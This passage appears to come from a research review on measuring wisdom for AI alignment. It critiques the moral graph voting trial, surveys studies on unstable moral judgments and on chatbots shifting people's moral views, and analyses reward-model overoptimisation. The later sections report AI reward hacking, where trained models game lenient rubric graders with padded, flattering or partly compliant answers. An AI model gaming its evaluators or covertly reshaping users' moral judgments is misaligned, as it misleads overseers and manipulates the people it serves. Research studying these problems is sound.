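Participants read three such stories, on themes close to their own card. For each story, they saw the two cards and said whether the narrator had become wiser, answering yes, no or not sure. If most voters said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The arrow applied only in a stated context, such as "when the user is in distress".

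The researchers showed voters a story because people asked only which value they preferred might have voted for whatever mattered most to them. A story shows what kind of improvement the question is about. It also gives voters a reason to consider, much as members of a citizens' assembly hear arguments before they vote. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a story makes voters more likely to use "wiser" in the intended sense but does not guarantee it.

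### How the arrows become a ranking

To find the wisest value for a context, the researchers use PageRank, the algorithm Google's founders invented to rank web pages. It gives a page a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it. In a moral graph, a value gets a high score if arrows point to it from other high-scoring values.

Suppose one person votes that value A is wiser than value B, and another votes that value D is wiser than A, so the arrows run B→A→D. A and D each have one direct vote, so they would tie in a simple count.

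PageRank breaks the tie by imagining a walker who moves from value to value. At each step, the walker follows an arrow with a probability of 0.85, the usual setting (called the damping factor), and otherwise jumps to any of the three values at random. No arrow leads away from D, so from there the walker always picks one of the three at random. A value's score is the share of time the walker spends on it. If B, A and D stand for the scores, then

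B = 0.15/3 + 0.85 × D/3

A = B + 0.85 × B

D = B + 0.85 × A

The scores must add up to 1, which gives about 0.18 for B, 0.34 for A and 0.47 for D. D scores highest because its one arrow comes from a value that is itself wiser than another value.

Klingefjord and colleagues compare this with filling an unusual job. A worldwide vote would pick the best-known candidate, but if everyone named the best person they knew, and an employer followed those referrals from one person to the next, the search could end with someone most voters had never heard of. They want to find values in the same way, because averages and popular votes would favour what they call the "fat middle of wisdom" over its "forward edge".

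The comparison assumes that if one value is wiser than a second, and the second is wiser than a third, then the first is wiser than the third. The Meaning Alignment Institute defended this assumption before the trial with an example about three people. If Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's, then Alice has reason to trust Betty's judgment of Carla's value. The argument works best when Betty compares her own value with Carla's, as the original design intended. In the trial, people voted on stories about fictional narrators, so the voters who put D above A may not have held A themselves. Alice has less reason to defer to them than to Betty.

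PageRank can also give one arrow a great deal of weight. Suppose that six values each have a single arrow, to A, and that A's only arrow leads to D. D narrowly ranks first, although only one arrow points to it and six point to A. Without that arrow, A would win easily. This weighting would help if the people who voted for the arrow from A to D had understood something that others had missed, but it would also magnify the effect of a few careless votes.

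### Eighty-five values and a hundred arrows

The final graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and one small cycle, a loop in which each value is supposedly wiser than the one before it. The researchers ignored that cycle's arrows when they ranked the values. They say they left something out about 4 per cent of the time because of disagreements they could not resolve.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's October 2023 report, *OpenAI x DFT*, gives different figures for the same trial. It counts 71 possible arrows with enough votes to consider. The researchers dropped two of these (just under 3 per cent) as "bidirectional" because voters disagreed about which value was wiser. That would leave 69 arrows, not 100. The report also describes a slightly different vote, in which people could call the change an increase in wisdom, a decrease or a move to an unrelated concern, or say they were unsure. Arrows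 also had to pass a test that removed stories with widely scattered answers.

The published accounts do not explain the difference. The researchers may have required fewer votes per arrow for the March 2024 paper. The two dropped arrows may also be the small cycle, because two arrows pointing in opposite directions between the same two values form a cycle. By either count, voters seldom disagreed about an arrow's direction.

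Each arrow must have had few votes behind it. Five hundred people reading three stories each cast at most 1,500 votes, an average of 15 per arrow if every vote went to one of the final hundred arrows. If 10 of 15 voters say yes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of the population who would agree runs from about 42 to 85 per cent. Nobody voted twice on the same story, so the trial did not test whether people's answers would last. OpenAI reports that many of the funded teams saw public opinion change from day to day, and *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) tested for such changes by repeating choices about who should get a kidney.

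### Why so few people disagreed about direction

Klingefjord and colleagues see the graph's coherence as a sign that people largely agree about what is wiser, but the stories could also explain it. GPT-4 chose the narrator's starting and ending values, and it was told to make the change look like a plausible gain. Anyone who thought the change was for the worse had to say so about a narrator who began tired and uninspired and ended happy.

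The same story is easy to reverse. A narrator used to follow every new interest, and bought a telescope and three astronomy books but finished none of the books. Then a friend suggested studying for twenty minutes every evening. By spring the narrator could find forty constellations, and realised that discipline had given their curiosity direction. Many readers would probably say this person had become wiser too.

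If a majority says yes to both versions, the arrow depends on which version GPT-4 wrote. The researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to read one version or the other. The arrow from discipline to curiosity would be more trustworthy if most readers accepted the original story and rejected its reverse. Klingefjord and colleagues report no such comparison. The word "bidirectional" suggests that GPT-4 may have written stories in both directions for at least one pair, but a few such pairs would not test all the arrows.

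A willingness to say yes could produce most of the graph by itself. Suppose each voter has a 60 per cent chance of approving any well-written story, whatever values it contains. With 15 voters per story, about 79 per cent of stories would win a majority. The test for scattered answers would remove some of these, but not the ones where most people happened to agree.

Cycles would also be rare. If GPT-4 usually writes stories that lead towards curiosity and seldom writes ones that lead away from it, the arrows can hardly form a cycle, even if the voters have no consistent view. The graph also has little more than one arrow per value, which makes cycles less likely. This undermines one of the method's safeguards. The Meaning Alignment Institute expected cycles to reveal questions on which one group can win only if another loses, because each group would claim that its own value was the wiser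 one. But voters can't complete a cycle if GPT-4 never writes a story proposing one of its arrows.

The researchers have a reasonable reply to part of this criticism. Reasons are supposed to change people's minds, and a voter who learns from a good story has not been manipulated. But this defence depends on voters also rejecting bad reasons, and generated advice can sway people even when they rate it poorly. The researchers say more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can move the vote. They suggest replacing the invented stories with real ones from participants' conversations. This would make it harder for GPT-4 to invent a gain, although somebody would still have to choose which stories to show.

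The weakness becomes more serious if an AI proposes changes to the graph, as the researchers hope a superintelligent one might. The researchers would then rely on people to check its reasoning. The Meaning Alignment Institute says this check works only if an AI cannot produce moral reasoning that "sounds good" for whatever change it proposes. The reversed astronomy story suggests that GPT-4 could already do so for at least some changes.

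### Agreement between Republicans and Democrats

The researchers' most appealing claim is that Republicans and Democrats came to agree on which values were wiser. Supporters of the two parties arrived at slightly different values in their conversations with the chatbot, and some then voted for a third value as wiser than either. On the abortion question, for example, voters agreed that helping a confused person engage with the confusion was better than helping her follow her intuition.

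To confirm the claim, the Meaning Alignment Institute searched its data for cases where a Republican and a Democrat had chosen different values but both voted for the same third value as wiser than their own. The search found such cases but does not establish how typical they are, since 500 people casting three votes each could produce some by chance. A stronger test would compare how often each party's supporters approved each judgment that one value is wiser than another, and check whether agreement between the parties was as high as agreement within them.

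The procedure also encourages agreement before anyone votes by deliberately steering people away from political goals. The Meaning Alignment Institute says the cards' wording makes it easier for people with different ideologies to accept the same card. In its example, a participant starts from white supremacy, and the chatbot looks for a more relatable motive, such as "protecting my community". Most people would endorse that motive but disagree about who belongs to the community or what it needs protection from.

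Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend restrictions of this kind in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025). They argue that if people can submit any text as a value, the alignment target will include slogans and group loyalties that no one can tell apart from what people really care about. They compare a definition of values to a grammar, which rules out some strings of words without telling anyone what to say. A card about attention leaves room for many concerns. But the comparison understates the effect on someone who mainly wants the law or the outcome to change, because that person has to say something else for the process to record.

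A developer can still use agreement on these cards to learn which considerations few people would object to in a given context. But neither this agreement nor agreement on the traits of a wise person settles how to answer the girl.

### What participants thought of the process

After the votes, participants saw their own value next to two neighbours in the graph, one that others had voted wiser and one less wise. When the researchers asked participants whether their value's position was fair, 89 per cent said yes, and 89.1 per cent felt well represented by the process.

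An appendix to the paper describes the first result more strongly. It says that the researchers asked people with a less wise value whether they endorsed the wiser one over their own, and that 89 per cent did. For this it cites the section about fairness, but someone can call their value's position in a ranking fair without endorsing the value above it. Similarly, a losing candidate may call an election fair and still believe the winner is the worse choice. Participants also saw a value ranked below theirs, which may have made their own value's position easier to accept.

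This affects the case for PageRank, because Klingefjord and colleagues cite the 89 per cent as evidence that wisdom carries over for at least one step. They reason that people whose values lost seemed to accept the winners. If those people were only accepting a fair procedure, the figure is weak evidence that they thought the winning values wiser.

The other survey answers were also favourable. About 70 per cent of participants said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75 per cent gained respect for the other participants. Democrats gained more respect than Republicans did, while Republicans were more likely to say the process had clarified their thinking. But nobody had yet used a model trained on the graph, and the Meaning Alignment Institute expects satisfaction to fall once the graph has consequences that some people dislike. OpenAI adds that some teams found the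 people they recruited online more optimistic about AI than others.

For comparison, the researchers ran two exercises, each with 300 participants, on Pol.is, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. One repeated an earlier Anthropic exercise that collected rules for a chatbot from the public. The other concerned the abortion question and started from 25 opening messages people had written in the moral graph trial. The moral graph process did better on every survey question the researchers compared.

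That is good evidence that people preferred the whole experience, but it does not show which part they liked. Participants in the moral graph trial talked to an attentive chatbot about their lives, received a polished summary of what they cared about, and read stories with happy endings. Pol.is users voted on other people's sentences. In the abortion exercise, the starting sentences were first reactions people gave before the chatbot interviewed them. The researchers could separate these influences by giving everyone the interview, then having half the participants vote on the cards directly and the other half vote on stories.

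### Cards that seemed to fit every question

The researchers also wanted the cards to apply to situations that nobody had asked about. Before reading the stories, participants looked at six value cards and selected the ones they thought wise to use for their chosen question. Some cards came from people who had answered that question, and others from people who had answered a different one. Participants selected 38.2 per cent of the cards from their own question and 38.3 per cent of the others.

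Klingefjord and colleagues read this as evidence that the cards generalise. They argue that if a card applied only to the question it came from, people would have chosen only cards from their own question. Many considerations do apply to more than one question. For example, helping someone to think for themselves might suit both the girl considering an abortion and the parent with the disobedient son.

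However, participants would have produced the same numbers if they approved just over two of any six cards that sounded sensible. A test of whether cards generalise needs to include some that people ought to reject, to show whether they approve cards selectively.

The researchers chose the cards in a way that made rejection less likely. From the most popular and the newest cards, they selected the six closest in meaning to each participant's own value. A card about weapons that would have looked absurd next to the abortion question was unlikely to appear, so the result is better evidence about similar cards than about all 85 values.

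The result is also hard to reconcile with the reason for building a graph. The researchers argue that values depend heavily on context, so they attach a context to every arrow. If people find a card just as suitable for a question about a riot as for one about homework, either context matters less than the researchers believe or participants weren't distinguishing closely between the cards. The researchers could find out which by adding a few cards that plainly don't fit, such as one about a child's sense of play for the question about weapons.

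### Whether expertise rises to the top

The researchers claim that PageRank finds expertise without anyone appointing experts. To test this, they used GPT-4 to identify 60 conversations in which a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. These participants had expressed 20 values. The most common, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22 per cent of the conversations. As the researchers added votes from more participants, it rose in the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes.

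This is the behaviour the researchers hoped for, but it concerns one value on one question. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among people with relevant experience, but most of them had expressed something else, so its rise doesn't show that they agreed. To connect the rise with their experience, the researchers would also need to show that the value was less common among people who had never faced the decision.

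This test shares a weakness with the Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale's items on painful events, because it treats experience as evidence of wisdom and the two are not the same. A woman who has considered an abortion knows things about the decision that others don't, but the ranking cannot show whether she also knows best what a chatbot should say to a frightened stranger.

### Outside the United States

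Klingefjord and colleagues say it is not yet known how well the method works in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. Participants also need about 15 minutes and have to describe what they attend to when they choose, which is easier for people used to talking about themselves. The Meaning Alignment Institute warned before the trial that people with better English or more education might get better cards, and that others might give up in frustration.

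GPT-4's role is another difficulty. It conducts the interview, writes the cards, identifies duplicates, pairs the cards and writes the stories. If it tends to present personal growth and independent thinking as gains in wisdom, it could write the same kind of story for a family in Lagos as for one in Ohio. In the American trial, the highest-ranked value in the part of the graph about religion was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which stresses the individual's conscience and relationship with their faith. Voters in a country where people look first to religious scholars or elders might rank it differently, but only if they were shown a story that presented moving away from this value as a gain in wisdom.

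In 2023 the Meaning Alignment Institute planned a worldwide run with 100 questions instead of three, for which it needed $50,000. It also planned to train a model on a larger graph. In *Wise AI*, a funding proposal for that work, Klingefjord conceded that the graph might have to be bigger than expected to improve on existing methods. The team later trained a model called WiseLLama-8B, but no one appears to have published a replication of the vote or a trial in another country. In December 2025 Edelman and colleagues still used the American trial as their example, and described structured approaches to values of this kind as "still mostly theoretical".

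## Whether people give the same moral judgment twice

Nobody in the American trial voted twice on the same story, so the trial cannot show whether a second vote a month later would produce the same arrows. Researchers have tested the stability of other moral choices by asking the same people the same question again, usually with small changes so that they wouldn't recognise it.

### Who should get the kidney

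*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* reports two studies in which people chose which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. Participants faced 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the patients switching sides and their details in a new order. The researchers recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for the other, and analysed responses from the 19 and 52, respectively, who answered at least half of the 600 questions.

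In the larger study, three of the repeated pairs were easy. In one, the first patient would gain twice as many years of life as the second, had an elderly relative to look after and could go back to work. Over 99 per cent of answers to this pair favoured the same patient. On each easy pair, people departed from their usual choice at most 1 per cent of the time. The other three pairs were controversial. In one, the first patient would gain 20 years, while the second would gain only 10 but had a dependant and had waited longer. On these pairs, people departed from their usual choice 12 to 14 per cent of the time. In the smaller study, which used simpler cases, they did so 5 to 10 per cent of the time on the harder pairs. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 18 per cent for controversial cases, somewhat higher than these averages.

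Counting how often people depart from their usual choice makes them look more consistent than they are, because even someone who answers by tossing a coin will match their own usual choice at least half the time. If a person makes their usual choice a share s of the time, two of their answers picked at random will differ with a probability of about 2s(1 − s). For the controversial pairs, this probability averages between 17 and 20 per cent across participants, including some who never changed their answer.

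Careless clicking doesn't seem to explain the inconsistent answers. Participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2 per cent of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 11 to 14 seconds compared with 9 or 10 for the rest. Their answers varied most when their other choices implied that they found the two patients almost equally deserving, which would give them no strong reason to pick the same one every time.

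Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, found similar rates for dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. They asked 288 people to rate six such acts on a seven-point scale twice, about a week apart. Half of the ratings changed, and 14 per cent crossed the midpoint between "should do it" and "should not". The correlation between the two occasions was 0.66, close to that of the steadier subscales of the Short Phronesis Measure.

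People may be less consistent when they compare answers from an AI. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of AI responses twice, three days apart, and preferred the same response in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. The group was tiny, and the questions were not moral ones. Participants could also call two responses about equal, so not every change was a reversal.

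### Learning or noise

A changed answer can come from further thought rather than a mistake. On Monday, someone might choose the patient with more years to gain, then think about fairness and on Friday choose the one who has waited longer. The moral graph depends on such changes, since its arrows are supposed to record what people learn about their values. A developer would want to keep these changes and discard the ones due to tiredness or chance.

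Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for signs of learning by asking 241 of the same people a third time. People who change their minds for a reason should normally keep the new answer, but the odds of crossing the midpoint were about five times as high for people who had already crossed it once, and who were therefore returning to their original side, as for those who hadn't. Only 16 per cent said they had changed their mind about any dilemma after thinking about or discussing it, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. Tests of open-minded and reflective thinking hardly predicted who would change. People don't always know why they changed an answer, but these results make learning an unlikely explanation for most of the changes.

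In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the kidney experiment with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual choice 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, to estimate how heavily the person weighed features such as child dependants or past crimes. They then split the participants at the median twice, once by how steady their repeated answers were and once by how steady their fitted models were.

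| Repeated answers | Fitted model | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier | Steadier | 147 | Relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them |
| Steadier | Less steady | 49 | Did the same, but began by weighing more features |
| Less steady | Steadier | 55 | Went on weighing many features in much the same way |
| Less steady | Less steady | 153 | Went on weighing many features, but changed the weights a good deal |

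Each of these patterns could reflect learning or noise. People who come to rely on one feature may have worked out what matters to them, or they may be tired after 200 comparisons and looking for a shortcut. Weights that keep changing may mean that someone is answering at random or judging each case on its merits. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone and also need people's reasons.

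A model can't reliably predict an answer that the person would not reliably repeat. When the researchers trained a model on each person's choices, its error rate was up to 16 percentage points higher for people in the bottom row than for those in the top row. For the bottom group, the predictions also tended to get worse over time.

Some answers may not express an opinion at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues examined two datasets of human ratings, of the kind developers use for training, in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). One person scored the same exchange of greetings ("Hello", "Hi there! How can I help you today?") 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. The researchers call this a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no preference to report. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to a chatbot's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model.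 The reply could seem balanced or evasive, so each score makes sense on its own. The researchers call this a constructed preference, one formed on the spot from whatever strikes the person at the time.

Most votes on the moral graph probably expressed constructed preferences, which people form when they are asked, because few people already have a settled view on whether "Igniting Curiosity" is wiser than "Inspiring Discipline". The votes can still reflect what people care about, but they are likely to depend on what the question brings to mind.

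### Errors that average out and errors that do not

A crowd can be stable even if its members are not. Suppose that 60 per cent of a population think a certain change of values is a gain in wisdom, and that everyone accidentally gives the opposite of their own view 14 per cent of the time. The expected share of yes votes is then

0.60 × 0.86 + 0.40 × 0.14 = 0.572

The errors shrink the majority but don't reverse it. A sample of 1,000 people would almost always produce a yes majority, even though one vote in seven is a mistake.

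The samples behind the moral graph were much smaller, averaging at most 15 votes per arrow. The table shows how often most of a sample would vote no when most of the population would vote yes.

| Population voting yes | 7 voters | 15 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 39% | 35% | 16% |
| 60% | 29% | 21% | 2% |
| 70% | 13% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 3% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |

The calculation assumes that voters are a random sample of the population, that they vote independently, that nobody answers "not sure" and that every arrow gets the same number of votes, although some arrows probably had more than 15 and others fewer. It also assumes that no votes went to stories that failed to produce an arrow, which favors the trial.

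Small samples can also create arrows that the population would reject. If GPT-4 wrote 200 stories, and 60 per cent of the population would accept each story in one half but only 40 per cent would accept each story in the other, a sample of seven votes per story would approve about 71 of the first hundred and 29 of the second. The graph would then have about 100 arrows, of which 29 were wrong. Nobody knows how evenly the public is divided on these stories, but having more people vote on each one would fix this problem.

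*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) cites studies in which people's moral judgments changed with the order of the scenarios and the wording of the question. In an extreme case from Ghafouri and colleagues, one person rated the harm of two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The requests meant much the same thing, but the person rated one 100 and the other 0. Adding more voters may partly cancel out the effects of a wording if it influences people in different ways, but not if it pushes most of them in the same direction.

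Suppose only 45 per cent of the population would call a change of values a gain in wisdom, but a well-written story persuades a fifth of the rest. The share voting yes rises to 56 per cent. A majority would then vote yes about 68 per cent of the time with 15 voters, and more than 99.9 per cent of the time with 1,001. A bigger sample would therefore make the wrong answer look more certain.

Unreliable raters can also differ from reliable ones in a consistent direction. In one of the datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the others. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of the prompts. Part of the gap in scores may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether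 filtering out inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

Voters can also influence one another. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, had 2,159 people judge personal disputes from Reddit, such as whether someone was wrong to hide being a millionaire from a partner. Some then saw what share of Reddit users agreed with them, but not the users' arguments. Afterwards, they switched sides or became less confident in 15.9 per cent of their judgments, compared with 5.3 per cent in a group that didn't see this information. A developer who showed voters a running total would therefore make their votes less independent, and averaging them less reliable.

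### When an AI supplies the persuasion

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* reports an experiment in which 1,269 people read advice written by ChatGPT, then judged whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. When the advice argued for pushing, 70 per cent said pushing was right, compared with 27 per cent when it argued against. When the advice gave no argument, the figures were 77 and 23 per cent. Crediting the same advice to an unnamed "moral advisor" made little difference.

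No group answered without advice, so the experiment doesn't show how far each recommendation moved people. But a gap of 43 to 54 percentage points is far larger than the changes people make from one week to the next on their own. If people respond to a bare recommendation as much as to a reasoned one, a vote cast after reading a story is weak evidence that the voter weighed the reasons in it.

A much larger study of AI persuasion, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), looked at political attitudes and donations. It compared AI systems with laypeople, elite debaters and professional canvassers in almost 19,000 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive than all three groups, beating the debaters by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. The AI systems' advantage seems to come from making more claims per conversation.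 When the researchers limited an AI to messages about as short and slow as the debaters' own, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it, but it still shifted people's agreement by about ten points.

In September 2026 the researchers went back to 2,782 of the participants, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, which was still detectable.

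These figures don't apply directly to the moral graph's stories. Participants in the trial read a short text and couldn't argue with it, and GPT-4 was older and weaker than most of the models in the persuasion study. Its instructions were also to make a change of values look like a plausible gain, not to persuade a particular reader. But people voted straight after reading, when any effect would probably be near its strongest. They may also have struggled to recognise a misleading story. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims (a correlation of 0.05), and readers have even less to check in a story about an invented narrator.

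Two smaller experiments suggest that AI influence on moral judgments can last at least two weeks. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with a chatbot that argued either from moral rules or from the consequences for everyone's well-being. Afterwards, the two groups differed by about 0.9 to 1.0 standard deviations in their inclination towards each kind of reasoning. When they answered the dilemmas alone two weeks later, they still differed by 0.5 to 0.7.

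Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, studied 53 young adults in Hong Kong. A chatbot argued for leniency on acts that participants had rated as seriously immoral, and for strictness on acts they had rated as mild. Ratings of the serious acts fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, and were 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings of the mild acts rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of acts that participants had discussed with a neutral chatbot stayed about the same. The researchers report further analyses that rule out another explanation for the changes, which is that extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle on a second occasion. Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing, so they probably didn't notice that one of them was trying to change their minds.

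A retest after two weeks could therefore make people's judgments look more stable than they are. People might repeat their earlier vote because the story still influences them, so the stability would partly reflect how persuasive GPT-4 was. A longer gap would let more of that influence fade, but it would also give people more time to change their minds for good reasons. Researchers would need to vary the story as well as the length of the gap.

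### A test of whether the arrows would last

Researchers could start with 20 arrows chosen at random from the moral graph. For each pair of values, GPT-4 and a model from another developer would each write two stories, one in each direction. Each participant would read only one of the four.

A replication would need far more than the original 15 votes per arrow. If 60 per cent of the population supported an arrow, two separate samples of 15 would both approve it only 62 per cent of the time. About 200 voters per story would be enough to distinguish 60 per cent support from an even split four times out of five. That makes 16,000 votes, which 1,600 people could cast if each read ten stories.

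The same people should vote again about six weeks later, without seeing their earlier answers. Half could reread their story, and the other half could see only the two values cards, to show how much their votes depend on having just read the story. Anyone who changed their vote could then look at both answers, say which one they stand by and explain why. A third vote some weeks later would show whether the changes lasted.

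A fresh sample of the same size should also vote on the same stories. If a fifth of people changed their votes but the new sample produced the same arrows, those changes would matter little for the graph. But if most readers accepted a change of values in both directions, their votes would mainly show that they liked the stories, even if they all repeated their votes six weeks later.

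## What happens when a model is optimised for a wisdom score

A researcher can learn a lot from a poor measure of wisdom. Suppose two groups of people differ by one standard deviation in the quality of their advice, and a test correlates with that quality at 0.25. Their average test scores should then differ by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and a study with 250 people in each group would detect that difference four times out of five. The scores are wrong for many individuals, but most of the errors cancel out in the averages.

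Training favours the answers that score highest, so it doesn't average out the test's errors. An answer can score high because it is good or because the test overrates it, and the less accurate the test, the more the highest scores are due to overrating.

### Picking the best of sixteen answers

The simplest way to optimise for a score is to have a model write several answers, score them all and keep the best, which machine learning researchers call best-of-n sampling. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 16 answers will on average score 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If quality follows a bell curve too, and the two are related in a straight line, then

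expected gain in quality = correlation × gain in score

If a wisdom score has a correlation of 0.25 with answer quality, the same correlation Glück and her colleagues found between the Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale and the Berlin task, choosing answers by that score raises quality by 0.44 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.85, the gain is 1.50. To match that gain with the weaker score, a developer would have to choose from about 600 million answers.

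Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) explain in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* why selecting for a high score only partly selects for quality. If a score is the sum of quality and independent noise, selection raises each in proportion to its variance. When the correlation between score and quality is 0.25, quality accounts for 6 per cent of the rise in the score and noise for 94 per cent. At 0.85, the shares are 72 and 28 per cent.

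If the correlation of 0.25 holds, using a weak score is wasteful but harmless, because quality still rises a little. That figure describes how people rank on two tests, though, and the correlation may be quite different among a single model's answers. In the study of Japanese and American adults, people who said more tended to get higher scores for wise reasoning, perhaps because they had thought of more. A chatbot's drafts are all fairly long already, and the longest may just be the most padded. If score and quality correlated at −0.25 among those drafts, picking the highest-scoring of 16 would make the advice 0.44 standard deviations worse.

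The correlation can also change during training. A developer may find that a score works well on a model's current answers, but training then teaches the model to write kinds of answers that the developer did not check.

### When the score rises and the quality falls

Gao and his co-workers measured how far a developer can optimise a model against a score before quality suffers. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the large one, then optimised a language model against the smaller models. The language model's scores from the large and small reward models both rose at first. Then the score from the large model began to fall, while the score from the smaller model kept rising.

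For best-of-n sampling, a simple formula described the true score:

R = d(α − βd)

The variable d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones (it is the square root of the KL divergence). The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the best of 16 answers would have a true score of about 0.90, the best of 150 would score 1.00, which is the peak, and the best of 60,000 would score only 0.66.

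Gao and colleagues point out that independent, bell-shaped noise can't produce this fall, because quality would then always rise with the score. The smaller reward models must have made errors of another kind, such as errors that get worse among unusual answers. Larger reward models and more data raised the peak. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The usual safeguard, a penalty for drifting from the starting point, worked much like stopping training early. It did not give better answers for the same amount of drift, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

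The models in that experiment were tiny by today's standards, but later research has found the same problem elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for direct preference optimisation, even though that method has no separate reward model to exploit. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that overoptimisation persists across the main training methods and in selection among finished answers. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

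Optimising for a flawed score does not always make quality rise and then fall. The effect depends on whether the score's errors favour particular kinds of answer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer. It still ranks the answers correctly, so selecting on it does no harm. The same paper cites a prompt change that raised the measured match between a model's explanations and the desired ones from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The model had copied the right vocabulary but was no more precise at finding defects.

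More data helps less than one might hope. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the 2022 experiment with a much larger reward model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain in quality grows roughly with

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the amount of drift that the developer allows. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. If a developer allows plenty of drift, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41 per cent.

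In both experiments, the judge that labelled the pairs was also the standard of truth, so the experiments measured only what is lost when a reward model learns from judgments. They could not measure the gap between those judgments and what developers want, which matters a great deal for wisdom. If the people comparing answers prefer confident, flattering ones, a reward model trained on a million comparisons will learn that preference very accurately.

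### Training against a rubric

A wisdom manual such as the Berlin one would most naturally enter training as a rubric, with a model as the grader. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the grader's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

The biases in a wisdom score include higher marks for long or flattering answers. Training can therefore raise the score by making answers longer or more flattering without improving their quality.

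Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small language model to answer medical and science questions, using rubrics written for each question. The grader was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. They checked the grading with three leading models from different companies, none of which was used in training.

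With the weak grader, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score soon levelled off. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit. On the medical questions, the share of these that all three panel members rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent with the weak grader but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with the strong one.

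Both graders made the same kinds of mistake. They gave full credit when an answer met half of a criterion, read into answers claims that were not there, and accepted a mention of the right topic in place of the right claim. Each mistake could also occur in a wisdom task. If a criterion required a reply to consider both the parents' and the daughter's views of her leaving home, a lenient grader might give credit to a reply that discusses only the parents' view, or one that just remarks that there are two sides to every story.

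Better grading did not solve the whole problem. The panel compared the original model's answers with those of a model trained with the strong grader on medical questions. Judging by the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of the prompts. When the same kind of judges assessed overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

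Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics were responsible. The rubrics put about 90 per cent of their weight on things an answer should contain and less than 9 per cent on things it should avoid. The facts a good answer needs are much easier to list than all the ways an answer can mislead. The researchers did not test this explanation by changing the weights, and they ran each set-up only once.

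Psychologists' criteria for wisdom have the same imbalance. All five Berlin criteria reward something an answer contains, such as knowledge, strategies or an awareness that people have different values, and none is mainly about what to leave out. A model trained on these criteria would learn to include such things even when answering the girl who is afraid of her stepfather, who needs an answer without most of them.

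Developers can make a rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tested a method that ignores a random part of the criteria at each training step, so the model can't rely on any one of them. A stronger judge then rated the model's answers up to 3 per cent higher on one outside benchmark and up to 7 per cent on another. However, the method can't add criteria that the rubric lacks.

### Two ways to train on a moral graph

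Klingefjord and his co-workers built a moral graph from the votes of 500 Americans. The graph ranks values, so a developer first has to turn it into judgments about answers. The researchers propose two ways to do this.

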